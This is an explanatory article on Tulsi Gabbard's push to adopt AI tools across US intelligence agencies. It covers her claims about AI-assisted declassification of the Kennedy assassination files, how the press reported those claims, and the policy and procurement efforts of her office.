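# Tulsi Gabbard's promotion of AI tools inside the US intelligence community

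## What Gabbard said about AI in intelligence work

The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates the spy services of the United States and advises the president on intelligence. Congress created the post in 2004 in response to the September 11 attacks. The director has a staff agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), and leads the 18 government organisations that make up the intelligence community. The best known are the CIA, which recruits human sources and analyses foreign intelligence, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. Others belong to departments such as State, Treasury and Energy. In the Congressional Record's *Nomination of Tulsi Gabbard* (2025), a senator put the community's budgets at more than $100 billion. The director oversees much of that money but does not run the agencies' daily work.

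Tulsi Gabbard, a former Democratic congresswoman from Hawaii and an Army Reserve officer, became director of national intelligence in February 2025 and submitted her resignation in May 2026.

Much of what the agencies write is secret, so before the public can see an old record, someone has to check it and decide what can be released. This is called a declassification review. Reviewers release the record after redacting, or blacking out, passages that could still harm national security, for example by exposing a source, and private information such as a living person's Social Security number. Finding Social Security numbers is a much easier task for a program than determining whether a 1963 cable still endangers anyone.

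In January 2025, President Trump ordered the release of records on the assassinations of John F. Kennedy, Robert F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King Jr. (Executive Order 14176). The Kennedy files became Gabbard's main example of what AI could do for her agencies.

### The conversation at the Amazon summit

Gabbard gave that example on June 10, 2025, in Washington, at a conference run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. ODNI's *DNI Transcript at AWS Summit* (2025) records her full, friendly conversation with Dave Levy, the AWS vice president for public-sector customers. She presented herself as a former customer of intelligence, in the Army and in Congress, who had too often sat through briefings on things already in the newspapers. She said better tools, most of them from private companies, would let collectors and analysts spend their time on "the things that only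 they can do".

Amazon had a commercial interest in the discussion. It already supplies the NSA and the CIA with very large systems for storing and exchanging classified information, according to Nextgov's *US spy chief wants intel community to get away from building its own tech*. Levy used the session to mention a new AWS cloud region for secret data. Gabbard said ODNI was working with AWS and others to find useful tools, and that she wanted the government to buy technology rather than build it. This doesn't make her statements false, but Levy didn't ask how well the tools work, and nobody on stage had much reason to raise the question.

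When asked how the agencies use AI today, Gabbard said that they had made progress and that there was "so much room for growth". She then mentioned a chatbot "deployed across the enterprise", but did not name it or its maker, say how many people used it, or give an example of what they used it for. She also did not say when it was introduced, so her audience could not tell whether the agencies already had it when she took office four months earlier.

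Gabbard then said that making it possible to use AI applications in the "top secret clouds" "has been a game changer". These clouds are commercial computing services, run apart from the public internet, that the government has approved for top secret data. The claim is plausible, because an analyst cannot paste a top secret cable into an ordinary chatbot, so an AI tool is of little use for the most sensitive work until it runs where the cables are stored. But she described only access to the tools, and gave no example of analysis that was better or faster because of it.

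She was more tentative about human resources. She said some agencies use AI for HR and other basic systems while others perhaps do not, and ODNI was still asking whether those tools work and whether better ones exist. If the right tools already exist, ODNI could buy them for all 18 agencies and "save a lot of money", though she gave no figure. The plan did not start as an AI plan. Three weeks earlier, according to Breaking Defense's *ODNI looking to reform contracting practices* (2025), she had talked about a startup that might supply a single HR contract covering every agency, and complained about contractors hired to supervise other contractors.

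Gabbard made news by saying that her Director's Initiatives Group (DIG), a task force she had announced in April 2025, had already used AI in declassification. She said her office had released "thousands, tens of thousands of documents" on the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and Senator Robert F. Kennedy, and that AI tools had let it do so "far more quickly" than having people look at every page. Her only example of what the tools looked for was material that might be "sensitive for living family members". She added that the office had acquired more tools for this purpose.

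Gabbard did not say which tools were used, how many of the pages they read, or whether a person checked the results. She also said "far more quickly" without giving a time for either side of the comparison, so the claim can be checked only against the records of the releases.

Gabbard mostly attributed the incomplete adoption of AI tools to the workforce. She said some long-serving staff needed "a change in culture", then partly corrected herself, saying "it's really about education", which meant knowing what tools exist and rethinking old routines. She wanted the workforce to ask "why are we doing it this way?"

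She also blamed buildings and rules. Staff at ODNI's headquarters had to sit in their cars to join a Zoom call, and the rules made it hard for company representatives to come in and discuss what they could offer. Her remedy was to create unclassified rooms in the building.

This diagnosis leaves out the possibility that some officers hold back from using AI tools because they doubt the output. Gabbard did not mention errors by AI tools at any point in the conversation. The closest she came to naming a limit was a general remark, near the end, that intelligence collection must stay within the Constitution.

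### Ten thousand hours of media

Gabbard's one numerical claim was that combing through 10,000 hours of open-source media (broadcasts and other material that anyone can obtain) would normally take eight people 48 hours, but takes one person one hour with AI.

The natural reading is that each of the eight people worked 48 hours, for a total of 384 person-hours, so the tools would have cut the labour by a factor of 384. Under the old method, each person would have got through about 26 hours of recordings per hour worked (10,000 ÷ 384), which is faster than anyone can listen. Playing everything once at normal speed would take 10,000 person-hours, or about 31 forty-hour weeks for a team of eight.

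She may instead have meant 48 person-hours in total, or six hours for each of the eight people. The saving would then fall to a factor of 48, but the old rate would rise to about 208 hours of media per hour of work, making it even less feasible to listen to everything.

Either way, the eight people were already taking a shortcut, perhaps by searching transcripts for keywords, sampling, or skimming programme summaries. Gabbard's figure therefore compares one search method with a faster one, and the figure's value depends on what each method finds. An ordinary keyword search can run through 10,000 hours' worth of transcripts in seconds, but that doesn't make it a substitute for eight analysts.

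Gabbard did not say what the people were looking for, which tool replaced them, or how often that tool misses relevant material or flags irrelevant material, all of which are needed to judge the claim. It would also help to know whether the one hour includes a person checking the results, which she did not say either. The reported time saving would be the same whether the tool found everything the eight people used to find, which would be an enormous gain, or only half of it, which would mean the agencies had given up coverage for speed.

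### How the press reported it

Several outlets relied on one Associated Press (AP) story, which Newsday (2025) and The Week (*Gabbard says AI is speeding up intel work*, 2025) ran with identical wording. The story differs from the transcript in important ways.

The AP reported Gabbard as saying that AI programs can save money and free up officers "when used responsibly". That condition isn't in the transcript, and it makes her sound more cautious than she was. The AP also changed her "tens of thousands of documents" to tens of thousands of pages, a much smaller quantity if the documents are long. ODNI made the transcript and could conceivably have cut something, but the text keeps her false starts and repeated words, which suggests that nobody edited it much.

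The AP also reported that AI had scanned the files for material that should remain classified. Gabbard introduced her example with the words "looking at classification and declassification", which may be the source of the AP's claim, but the example itself was about living relatives. The tools may well have searched for classified material too, although she didn't say so.

The headlines then shifted from AI scanning the files to AI deciding which to release. The Hill ran *Gabbard: AI used to decide continued JFK files' classification*, and The Daily Beast ran *Tulsi Gabbard Admits She Asked AI Which JFK Files Secrets to Reveal* (2025). Leeman's article for the news site Mediaite, *Tulsi Gabbard Fed JFK Files Into AI Program*, was similar. The Independent's headline, *Tulsi Gabbard says she used AI to decide which JFK assassination files to release*, was just as strong, but Baio's article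 was more careful. Baio quoted the remark about family members, noted that the March release had exposed living people's Social Security numbers, and said the extent of AI's role was unclear.

Gabbard never said that AI decided anything, but the headlines suggesting it did had some basis. She contrasted the new method with one in which humans looked at "every single one of these pages", which implies that people did not look at every page under the new method. If no person reads a page and the tool flags nothing on it, the tool has in effect cleared that page for release. She did not describe ODNI's procedure, so her remarks don't show whether any page of the Kennedy files was released that way.

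The forecast that the work would take months or years is even more poorly sourced. The AP wrote that "experts" had predicted it, in a sentence that ends with "Gabbard said", so the forecast could be hers or the reporter's background. The Hill attributed it to the experts, and The Daily Beast attributed it to Gabbard. GovCIO's *AI in Top-Secret Clouds Is a 'Game Changer' for IC, DNI Says* (2025) presented it as something that had already happened. According to that article, Gabbard said that human analysts had once taken months or years and that the AI tools now doing the work ran inside the secure clouds. The transcript doesn't include the forecast, mention experts or link the clouds to the Kennedy files, and none of these outlets named an expert.

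GovCIO also credited her with remarks on the limits of older on-premise systems and on the cloud's "scalability and agility", but she made none of these remarks on stage. The trade outlet MeriTalk reported that she called AI tools in general a "game changer", though the sentence it quoted two paragraphs later was about AI in top secret clouds.

Nextgov, whose reporter was in the room, wrote that AI had helped scan files on the King and Robert Kennedy assassinations, but Gabbard had named John and Robert Kennedy. The mix-up is understandable because ODNI elsewhere credits the DIG with releasing the files on all three men. The transcript, which does not mention King, is the better starting point for establishing which files AI was used on. Nextgov, MeriTalk and GovCIO all repeated the 10,000-hour figure without doing the division.

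### What she had said before

Gabbard had discussed AI before June. Before her confirmation, she answered nearly 200 written questions in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Additional Prehearing Questions for Tulsi Gabbard* and mentioned AI in four of her answers.

Two of them concern declassification. In the first, she agreed with a 2020 finding by the Public Interest Declassification Board, a federal advisory body, that the government classifies too much for too long. She wrote that technologies like AI "must be leveraged" to manage, review and declassify information more efficiently. In the next answer she wrote, more mildly, that AI "could streamline the review process" and help with the volume of material. By June, AI had already been used for this.

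In her written answers, Gabbard presented AI alongside promises of clearer classification guidelines, training for the people who apply them, audits of how agencies classify, and consultation with historians about which records matter most. She did not mention these other promises at the summit.

Her other two mentions of AI are broader. On science and technology, she credited the agencies with significant progress in fields such as AI and quantum computing and warned that adversaries were investing aggressively. On threats, she listed AI among the emerging technologies that bring opportunities and challenges, "necessitating robust innovation and regulation". She expected it to help reshape world politics over the next two decades. She did not call for AI regulation in her prepared speech in May or on the Amazon stage in June.

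Gabbard gave the May speech at the GEOINT Symposium in St. Louis, an annual gathering for people who work in geospatial intelligence, which draws on satellite imagery and maps. In *DNI Remarks as Prepared for Delivery at GEOINT 2025*, Gabbard (2025) wrote that AI was "already transforming nearly every sphere of endeavor". She saw its promise most clearly in combining human sources, intercepted signals and imagery, which together could show more than any one alone and more than an unaided person could work out in the time available.

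In the prepared text, she then says there is "no replacement for the human bearing in life or work", but that analysts' roles are changing and the analyst of the near future must learn to "understand, engage, and direct AI". *GEOINT Symposium 2025 Day One Recap* (2025), by the event's host, USGIF, quotes the passage on combining sources as she delivered it, but the quotation stops just before the sentence about humans.

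## What the release records show about AI and the assassination files

Executive Order 14176, which Trump signed on January 23, 2025, covered records on the assassinations of John F. Kennedy, Robert F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King Jr. A 1992 law required the government to publish all its John F. Kennedy assassination records by October 2017, unless the president certified that a disclosure would do serious harm. Trump and then Joe Biden let agencies keep withholding passages, so by 2025 the material still withheld was mostly blacked-out parts of records the public could otherwise read. No such law covered the other two sets of files, and much of that material was still on paper in government storage. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Declassification of Records Concerning the Assassinations of President John F. Kennedy* (2025), gave the DNI and the attorney general 15 days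 to plan the full release of the John F. Kennedy records and 45 days to review the other two sets and plan their release.

This difference affects how much AI could help. Agencies had been reviewing the John F. Kennedy redactions for years, and lifting them mainly required a decision. The other files were on paper that someone had to find, sort and scan before any software could read it.

ODNI announced the releases in *Previously-Classified President John F. Kennedy Assassination Collection Records Now Released* (2025), *Director Gabbard and Secretary Kennedy Statement on Release* (2025) and *DNI Gabbard, in Partnership with DOJ, FBI, CIA, and NARA* (2025). The National Archives (2025) published its own accounts. The Justice Department's *Department of Justice Coordinates Release of Files* (2025) covers the King papers.

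| Files | First release | Pages | Redactions | Who did the work, according to officials | Do officials mention AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John F. Kennedy | March 18, 2025 | About 80,000 | None | National Archives archivists, technicians, digitisation and web teams | No |
| Robert F. Kennedy | April 18, 2025 | About 10,000, with 50,000 more found | Minimal, for privacy | The DIG, the National Archives and other agencies, scanning "manually" | No |
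| Martin Luther King Jr. | July 21, 2025 | Over 230,000 | Minimal, for privacy | National Archives staff and other agencies, with "hundreds of hours" from Justice Department lawyers | No |

The National Archives posted the two Kennedy sets in batches. The Assassination Archives and Research Center's *JFK Assassination Records* (2025) lists five batches on John F. Kennedy, posted between March 18 and April 3 and totaling 77,857 pages. The same group's *Records Related to the Assassination of Senator Robert F. Kennedy* lists 10,185 pages in April, 64,686 on May 7 and 9,653 on June 12.

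By the time Gabbard spoke at the Amazon summit on June 10, the government had put about 150,000 pages online in some 4,300 PDF files. Her "tens of thousands of documents" were probably pages. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases More Than 60,000 Additional Pages* (2025) uses "documents", "files" and "pages" for the same quantities, so the AP's switch to "pages" brought her figure closer to the record.

After the King release, the National Archives (2025) wrote that it had published in five months what would usually take more than two years. That estimate is the closest match in the official record to the forecast of "months or even years" that the AP attributed to experts. The agency credited around-the-clock work by its archival staff and web team, along with a streamlined process, and did not mention AI. If AI had made most of the difference, this was an obvious place to mention it, though the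 omission proves little by itself because a press office has no duty to list its software.

### The release without redactions

On March 17, 2025, Trump toured the Kennedy Center and announced that the government would release the John F. Kennedy files the next day. ABC News' *Trump's promise to release JFK files sets off all-night scramble* (2025) quotes his instruction: "Just don't redact."

The announcement surprised Trump's national security team, according to *In rush to release Kennedy files, personal information went public, too* (2025), a New York Times report, although officials had been preparing the records since January. Shortly before 5 p.m., a senior Justice Department official emailed lawyers who normally handle foreign surveillance requests. The official wrote that the FBI had already done an initial declassification review, but the lawyers had to provide "a second set of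 eyes". Reuters saw an email ordering them to review 400 to 500 documents each, according to RTÉ's *US Justice Department 'urgently' reviews JFK files before release*. Unnamed sources told ABC News that lawyers from across the division read through the night, so the best-documented review of the files before their release was manual.

The lawyers could probably have changed little. ODNI announced that Gabbard had directed every intelligence agency to hand over its records unredacted for immediate release. The only exceptions it listed were records under court seal, grand jury material and certain tax records, which needed legal steps before release.

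By Tuesday night about 63,000 pages were online, and they exposed the Social Security numbers of more than 400 people. The Washington Post found about 3,500 instances, many of them duplicates, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider. The files also contained at least one CIA agent's complete personnel file. *Released JFK files reveal Social Security numbers of former staffers* (Haslett and Brennan, 2025) identified two former congressional investigators, Joseph diGenova, 80, and Christopher Pyle, 86, whose birth dates and birthplaces were also made public. *People named in JFK assassination documents are not happy* (Courthouse News, 2025) reported that one document gave the Social Security numbers of more than two dozen people who had sought security clearances in the 1990s to review Kennedy records. The National Archives began screening the files for Social Security numbers on Wednesday,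 the day after publishing them. Officials promised the affected people new numbers, and credit monitoring until those arrived.

DiGenova, a former lawyer for Trump's campaign, blamed the exposure on incompetent reviewers and said he did not think the rush had anything to do with it. The evidence suggests instead that someone above the reviewers decided to release the records unredacted. The National Archives said in a statement, carried by The Journal's *People named in JFK assassination documents are not happy* (2025), that it had released the records without redactions to maximise transparency and that some contained living people's personal information. It issued the statement after the exposure, when it had reason to present a mistake as a policy. But one person with knowledge of the effort told the Times that officials had known beforehand that some personal information would come out.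 That is a single anonymous source, though the account fits what Trump had said in public. Gabbard praised the absence of redactions on the day of the release.

John Davisson, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit research group, raised the matter with a House task force on April 1. In *Statement of John Davisson*, Davisson (2025) noted that the 1992 law let the government postpone disclosures that would unjustifiably invade someone's privacy, and that the National Archives normally withholds Social Security numbers. He wrote that it was difficult to see how any agency could have reviewed 60,000 pages in the 24 hours allowed. He asked Congress to make privacy procedures enforceable and to fund the offices that review records for release.

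Davisson also noted that the National Archives had previously published many of the same records with the personal information blacked out, and that the new release removed those redactions. The older copies showed where many of these numbers were, so nobody needed an AI tool to find them.

Lauren Harper, who works on government secrecy at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, asked why agencies had not used automated tools. She wrote in *JFK release highlights inept declassification process* that Social Security numbers are among the easiest things to redact with machine learning. They have nine digits in a fixed pattern, so even an ordinary text search will catch most of the cleanly typed ones. Harper was sure the CIA and FBI had such tools and thought the National Archives probably did. She suggested that the failure might be due to missing technology at the National Archives or the recent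 firing of its head, and she did not want the government to conclude that large releases are too risky.

Harper may have overestimated the National Archives. In September 2024, the National Archives (2024) listed AI that redacts personal information before publication as one of its goals. Its *Inventory of NARA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases*, updated in February 2026, still lists that tool as a pilot, with staff comparing a custom model on Amazon's cloud against a Google service. Better technology would probably not have prevented the exposure, because the president had ruled out redactions.

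### Where AI could have helped

Gabbard's claim does not fit the March release well. Once Trump had decided to publish everything, scanning a page for secrets could not affect whether it was released. If someone ran a privacy tool on those files, either it missed personal information about hundreds of people or nobody acted on what it found.

The later John F. Kennedy batches provide little evidence about the role of AI. They came to about 14,500 pages, and scanning delayed their release. The National Archives had said from the start that it would post records as it digitised them.

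AI could have helped earlier, between the January order and Trump's announcement, for instance by sorting the remaining redactions while officials wrote their release plan. Such work might not be visible in the published files. Gabbard, however, credited the DIG, which she announced only on April 8, five days after the last of those batches. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Establishes Task Force to Restore Trust in the Intelligence Community* (2025) described the group as "already hard at work", so it may have handled Kennedy files before it was announced. The same announcement listed the "declassification and release" of all three sets among the actions the group had already carried out. That list is weak evidence of who did what, because the first Robert F. Kennedy pages came out ten days later and the King files more than three months later.

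The Robert F. Kennedy files are a better fit. ODNI put the DIG in charge of them and published them with Social Security and tax numbers blacked out, so a tool would have had something to look for. But the April batch seems to have been mostly manual work. In a statement, Jim Byron, who was running the National Archives day to day, described "hand-sorting, preparing, digitizing and reviewing each page" and said members of the DIG had joined that effort (Edwards, 2025, *Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard Visits National Archives*). Gabbard similarly told Trump's cabinet on April 10 that more than 100 people were "working around the clock" to scan the Robert F. Kennedy and King papers, according to Fox News' *DNI Tulsi Gabbard releases RFK assassination files*. Two months later, she described having people look at every page as the old way of doing things.

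That leaves the batch of May 7, when the National Archives posted almost 65,000 pages. Less than three weeks earlier, on April 18, ODNI had said that agencies had found another 50,000 pages in FBI and CIA warehouses. Someone had to check them for Social Security numbers, tax numbers and grand jury information in that time, and software could have saved many hours. Privacy screening also fits the one example Gabbard gave, but she spoke of things that might be sensitive for living relatives "to be made aware of", so she may have meant warning families rather than redacting. ODNI later gave the King family two weeks to review the files before their release.

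The evidence favours a modest version of the claim, that AI probably helped to screen the Robert F. Kennedy files for private information, most likely in the May batch. This is an inference from the timing and the kind of redactions, since no official has described such a process. Neither ODNI nor the National Archives has named a tool or vendor, or given an accuracy figure, for any of the three releases. The National Archives' inventory lists an AI search tool for records on the aviator Amelia Earhart but nothing for the assassinations, though it would not include tools that ODNI ran itself. The Dallas Express reported that when the third Robert F. Kennedy batch came out, two days after the summit, Gabbard credited the painstaking work of analysts at three agencies.

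Even if AI allowed the files to be checked "far more quickly," they may not have come out much sooner, because software that reads pages doesn't speed up searching a warehouse or scanning old paper. There was also little sign of AI in March, when it could have helped readers. Scholars complained that the National Archives had supplied no index or workable search tool for the new John F. Kennedy files, according to ABC News' *A dump of JFK-related records reveals past CIA secrets*.

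### What government trials have found

Automated declassification works in some settings, and the best evidence for this predates Gabbard's tenure. In October 2022, the State Department began a pilot on diplomatic cables, the written reports sent between embassies and Washington. Jeffery Charlston, who headed the division that reviews the cables, described the results in the historians' magazine Perspectives on History in 2023.

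The department's data scientists trained a model on human reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996. The model sorted cables into those that were safe to release, those that had to stay secret, and those it could not classify with confidence. The team then tested it on cables from 1997, comparing its decisions with those of human reviewers. Its decisions to release were correct 99.29% of the time and its decisions to withhold 81.43% of the time. Charlston wrote that the model was designed to be overprotective and that people validated every decision to withhold.

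For the 1998 cables, reviewers first read a sample by hand, and the data scientists retrained the model on the results. The model then sorted all 121,536 cables in 20 minutes. It marked 72,891 as safe for the department to release and 1,427 as secret, and left 47,218, or 39%, undecided. Some of the undecided cables were ambiguous even to experts, and others contained other agencies' secrets, which made them hard for the model to classify. Charlston reported that the program had cut labour by more than 60%, even after counting the data scientists' time.

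When secrets are rare, a tool can be right about nearly every page it clears and still miss a large share of them. If the 99.29% figure is the share of release decisions that were right, and if it held for 1998, then about 520 of the 72,891 cleared cables should have stayed secret. On the same assumptions, the model correctly withheld only about 1,160, so it would have cleared almost a third of the secret cables on which it reached a decision. This is not an estimate of leaks, because human reviewers were confirming the results and also handled the undecided cables, which probably included many of the secrets.

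The program kept growing, and by June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the volume people had to read by 80%, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). The department kept people in the process to check quality, handle uncertain cables and notice when the topics changed. Eric Stein, a senior official there, said the model was 97% as accurate as humans and that some of the remaining 3% came from problems with the data, Federal News Network reported.

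Cables are close to an ideal case because they were digital from the start, they share a format, and the department had years of past decisions to train on. The King files include FBI memos, CIA records, State Department papers and documents from a Canadian police force, most of them scanned from old paper. A tool would probably do worse on such a mixture. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026), a paper on using language models to review government documents, notes that an earlier model's performance fluctuated when its training documents came from a different office or reviewer.

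Newer government work has produced little that outsiders can check. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) describes a May 2025 briefing by the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security, which was testing models on real data to see which suit declassification. In July, five weeks after Gabbard's speech, the CIA showed the board several tools it used to speed up parts of its own declassification work. This makes her claim more plausible, because at least one of her agencies had working tools that summer. But the CIA briefing was classified, and the board published no accuracy figures and did not say whether anyone had used the tools on the assassination files. Other officials were further behind. In April 2025, ODNI and Pentagon representatives briefed the board on reviewing government records about unidentified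 objects in the sky, and discussed the need for resources, tools and a secure shared platform.

### What an error rate means for 230,000 pages

An example with invented percentages shows why the missing accuracy figures matter. Suppose a release has 230,000 pages, about the size of the King release, and 1% of them, or 2,300, are sensitive. Suppose also that a tool misses 2% of the sensitive pages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

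The tool would flag 2,254 sensitive pages and 11,385 harmless ones, and would miss 46 sensitive pages. People would check about 13,600 pages instead of 230,000, which at a minute per page would take about 230 hours instead of more than 3,800.

If the "hundreds of hours" that Justice Department lawyers spent on the King release means fewer than 1,000, they had less than 16 seconds for each of the 230,000 pages. They spent some of that time digitising, so they can't have read everything closely. They may have handled only part of the files, or relied on staff at other agencies or on software, but the department did not say.

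Whether 46 missed pages is acceptable depends on what is on them. Disclosing a secret source's name is permanent, whereas the government can replace a disclosed Social Security number. The misses may also cluster, since a tool that fails on faded carbon copies could miss the same person's details on every page of a file. The tool should be compared with human reviewers, who also miss things, but no agency has published an error rate for the people who worked on these releases.

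Checking the tool afterwards would be laborious. The 46 pages would be scattered among more than 216,000 that the tool had cleared. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of them by random sampling, reviewers would need to read about 13,600 cleared pages, which would double their work. Testing the tool first on records that people have already reviewed, as the State Department did, takes much less work. The John F. Kennedy collection, with its decades of human redactions, would have been a good place to run that test.

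## How her office tried to spread AI across the agencies

Gabbard inherited a policy of spreading AI across the agencies. On January 17, 2025, three days before the Biden administration ended, her predecessor Avril Haines signed Intelligence Community Directive 505 (ICD 505), which sets rules for how the agencies acquire, use and oversee AI. The directive, titled *Artificial Intelligence* (ODNI, 2025), is meant to "accelerate and increase" AI adoption within the law and the community's ethical commitments.

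ICD 505 applies to the whole intelligence community, with a few exemptions. Most of its rules don't apply to free public AI tools that officers use on the same terms as everyone else. Agencies also don't have to follow the directive when they test a company's product before deciding whether to buy it.

The duties for everything else are substantial. The DNI must appoint a chief AI officer for the whole community, and each agency must appoint its own. Agencies must audit their AI systems, keep testing them for unexpected changes in performance, and assess their effects on privacy and civil liberties. They can waive the minimum risk practices, but must report each waiver to the community's chief AI officer within three days. Staff remain responsible for conclusions they reach with AI and must be able to reject its findings.

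The directive also requires the chief AI officer to designate a central registry, where agencies must record every AI model they use. If ODNI set up the registry and followed its own rules, the tools that Gabbard credited with speeding up declassification of the Kennedy files should be in it, and ODNI should have audited them. The registry is for the agencies' own staff, so the public cannot check whether this happened.

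The Trump administration kept ICD 505. A later technical amendment aligned it with the president's orders ending federal diversity programmes but did not change the goal of faster adoption.

Gabbard also inherited working technology, including Amazon's classified clouds at the CIA and NSA. In January 2024, The Japan Times (2024) reported that an arm of ODNI was already working with companies and universities to make large language models, the technology behind chatbots, safe for intelligence work. The concerns were that a model might leak secrets or make things up.

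### Buying instead of building

Gabbard's main proposal was that the government should stop building technology it could buy. In remarks quoted by Nextgov, she said that building it is "really not what the government is best at doing". A company can spread its development costs over many customers, and buying leaves agency staff free to do intelligence work.

Haines had said similarly in 2024 that the private sector "increasingly possesses certain unique and specialized talent, knowledge and capabilities" that the government lacks. Gabbard went further and made that observation a purchasing rule, though the agencies had relied heavily on contractors for at least two decades.

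The agencies had also built some of their most sensitive tools themselves. Nextgov cites XKeyscore, the NSA's system for searching intercepted internet traffic, and a set of hacking tools designed largely by a CIA development branch. An agency can't buy such tools off the shelf, and might not want a supplier to know it needs them. Buying makes much more sense for HR software, and for general-purpose AI models, where an agency would struggle to match the leading companies.

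The obvious drawback is that agencies come to depend on a few suppliers. Once an agency has moved its files and routines onto one company's cloud, leaving is expensive. In 2026 Amazon announced a $1 billion incentive programme to help intelligence agencies move to the cloud, and the CIA plans to use it, according to SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026). Such an incentive doesn't make it cheaper for an agency to leave later.

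Trump's own policy later treated this as a serious problem. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which he signed on June 5, 2026, accused previous administrations of fostering "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". It told agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Gabbard had raised neither risk on stage at the Amazon event.

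The agencies also have to do a lot of testing on the tools they buy. Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's director of AI, listed drift, explainability and trustworthiness as concerns, CIO Dive reported. Drift means that a tool's performance changes as its data or model changes. A supplier's update could cause this even if no one at the agency had changed the system, and under ICD 505 it is up to the agency to notice.

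### One tool for 18 agencies

Gabbard also wanted ODNI to find tools that worked and buy them for all 18 agencies. ODNI would negotiate one larger order, and staff from different agencies would use the same system.

This could work well for HR, her own example, because every agency has to hire people and manage leave. Analysis is harder to standardise. An NSA linguist working through intercepted calls, an imagery analyst and a Treasury official tracing payments need different things from an AI tool, so a shared product might not suit any of them very well.

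Secrecy rules also make it harder for agencies to share a model. Under ICD 505, if a model could plausibly reveal classified data it has been exposed to, its output by default takes the highest classification of that data. If a single chatbot were exposed to the CIA's most restricted files, many people at other agencies could not read its answers. Agencies could run separate copies of the same product, which would keep the bulk discount but give up much of the sharing.

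The agencies might not go along with the effort. Aaron Lukas, a career CIA officer who became Gabbard's deputy, told the Senate Intelligence Committee in written answers (2025) that he could not "honestly say that ODNI has major visible impacts on CIA operations", and that many CIA officers regarded their own agency as the community's leader. So even if ODNI negotiated a good contract, the largest agencies might still prefer their own.

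Her third and much simpler proposal was to add more unclassified rooms at ODNI's headquarters in McLean, Virginia. Companies could demonstrate products there without entering secure areas, and staff could take video calls indoors. Small companies would probably gain most, since established contractors already have people with security clearances. The drawbacks are the building work, keeping visitors and their devices away from secrets, and more time spent listening to sales pitches. These seem minor compared with the risks of the other two proposals, and the rooms could be useful even if ODNI never bought a shared AI tool.

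### What ODNI had finished by March 2026

On March 26, 2026, ODNI summarised a year of technology work in *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* (2026). The summary mostly covers cybersecurity and does not mention the unclassified rooms or a shared AI tool for all 18 agencies.

| Measure | Status ODNI gave |
|---|---|
| Shared repository of security authorisations | Launched |
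| Policies for accepting security approvals across the agencies and the Department of War | Issued |
| "Zero Trust" strategy, which protects data wherever it sits instead of relying on a secure network | Defined and rolled out |
| Automated searches for intruders on agency networks | Expanded |
| Joint use of classified commercial cloud data centres with the Department of War | Partnership in place |
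| Policy framework, governance and standards for faster AI adoption | Being developed |

The repository may be the most useful measure for spreading AI, although ODNI did not present it as an AI measure. An agency has to check that new software is secure before running it on a classified network. CyberScoop's *ODNI tackles AI, threat hunting, app cybersecurity in year-one tech review* (2026) explains that the repository lets one agency rely on tests another has already done. This removes an obstacle to buying AI tools and still lets each agency choose what suits it. However, a flaw that one agency misses in testing could now spread to several others.

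ODNI gave savings figures only for its cloud partnership with the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. It said that sharing data centres had cut costs in half and was "ultimately saving hundreds of millions of taxpayer dollars". ODNI is the only source for both figures, and it gave no starting cost, contract or period. The word "ultimately" suggests that some of the money had yet to be saved.

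Even if the figures are right, the saving is small for the intelligence community as a whole. The administration requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program for fiscal year 2027, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Even if all $500 million were saved in one year, it would be about 0.6% of that request. The saving would also come from sharing data centres, so it is little evidence of whether AI tools save money.

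The AI framework was unfinished, as Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026) correctly reported. CyberScoop's article opened by saying that the year's work had "led to policy standards" for using AI in cyber defence, but the summary it quoted says ODNI was "developing" them. Defense One's source was an unnamed ODNI official speaking under ground rules that came with the news release, so its article doesn't independently confirm the rest of ODNI's list.

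It is also unclear what the framework would add. ODNI wanted it to accelerate AI adoption and improve interoperability, but ICD 505 had set both goals 14 months earlier. The directive also ordered a risk management framework, a set of standards and guidance on data about Americans. ODNI may have been carrying out those orders or writing something to replace them, and the summary doesn't mention the directive.

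ICD 505 gave most of the work to the intelligence community's chief AI officer, and Haines had appointed one. In July 2026, Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* reported that it was unclear whether anyone still held the job.

### The attempt to take over In-Q-Tel

In the week of the March summary, Politico reported that Gabbard wanted to put In-Q-Tel under ODNI's management, according to Defense One. In-Q-Tel is a CIA-backed nonprofit investment firm that has worked for the national security agencies since 1999, investing in young companies whose technology the agencies could use. Axios' *In-Q-Tel pivots strategy for "forward-deployed" warfare and espionage* (2026) notes that the firm helped the rise of Palantir, now a major supplier of data analysis software to the government, and of the weapons maker Anduril.

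The plan fits her other proposals. If ODNI were to choose technology for 18 agencies, controlling the firm that finds much of it early would help. Defense One wrote that the move could give ODNI a better view of how new technologies spread through the agencies and more say in coordinating them.

The CIA and others objected that the change could disrupt In-Q-Tel's independence. The objection has some merit, because a firm that invests in start-ups needs the freedom to back products officials haven't asked for yet. But the CIA was also defending its own close relationship with the firm, and an investor tied mainly to one agency may neglect what the others need.

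The bid seems to have failed or lapsed, though there is no clear public account of how it ended. In May 2026 In-Q-Tel's chief executive, Steve Bowsher, told Axios about a new strategy of fewer and larger investments, and Axios still introduced the firm as one "birthed from the CIA". Stronger evidence came in October, when the Department of War announced an agreement to use In-Q-Tel's scouting for its own technology programmes. *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters* (2026) names In-Q-Tel and the CIA as the department's partners. If ODNI had taken over the firm, one would expect ODNI to be the partner.

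### After Gabbard

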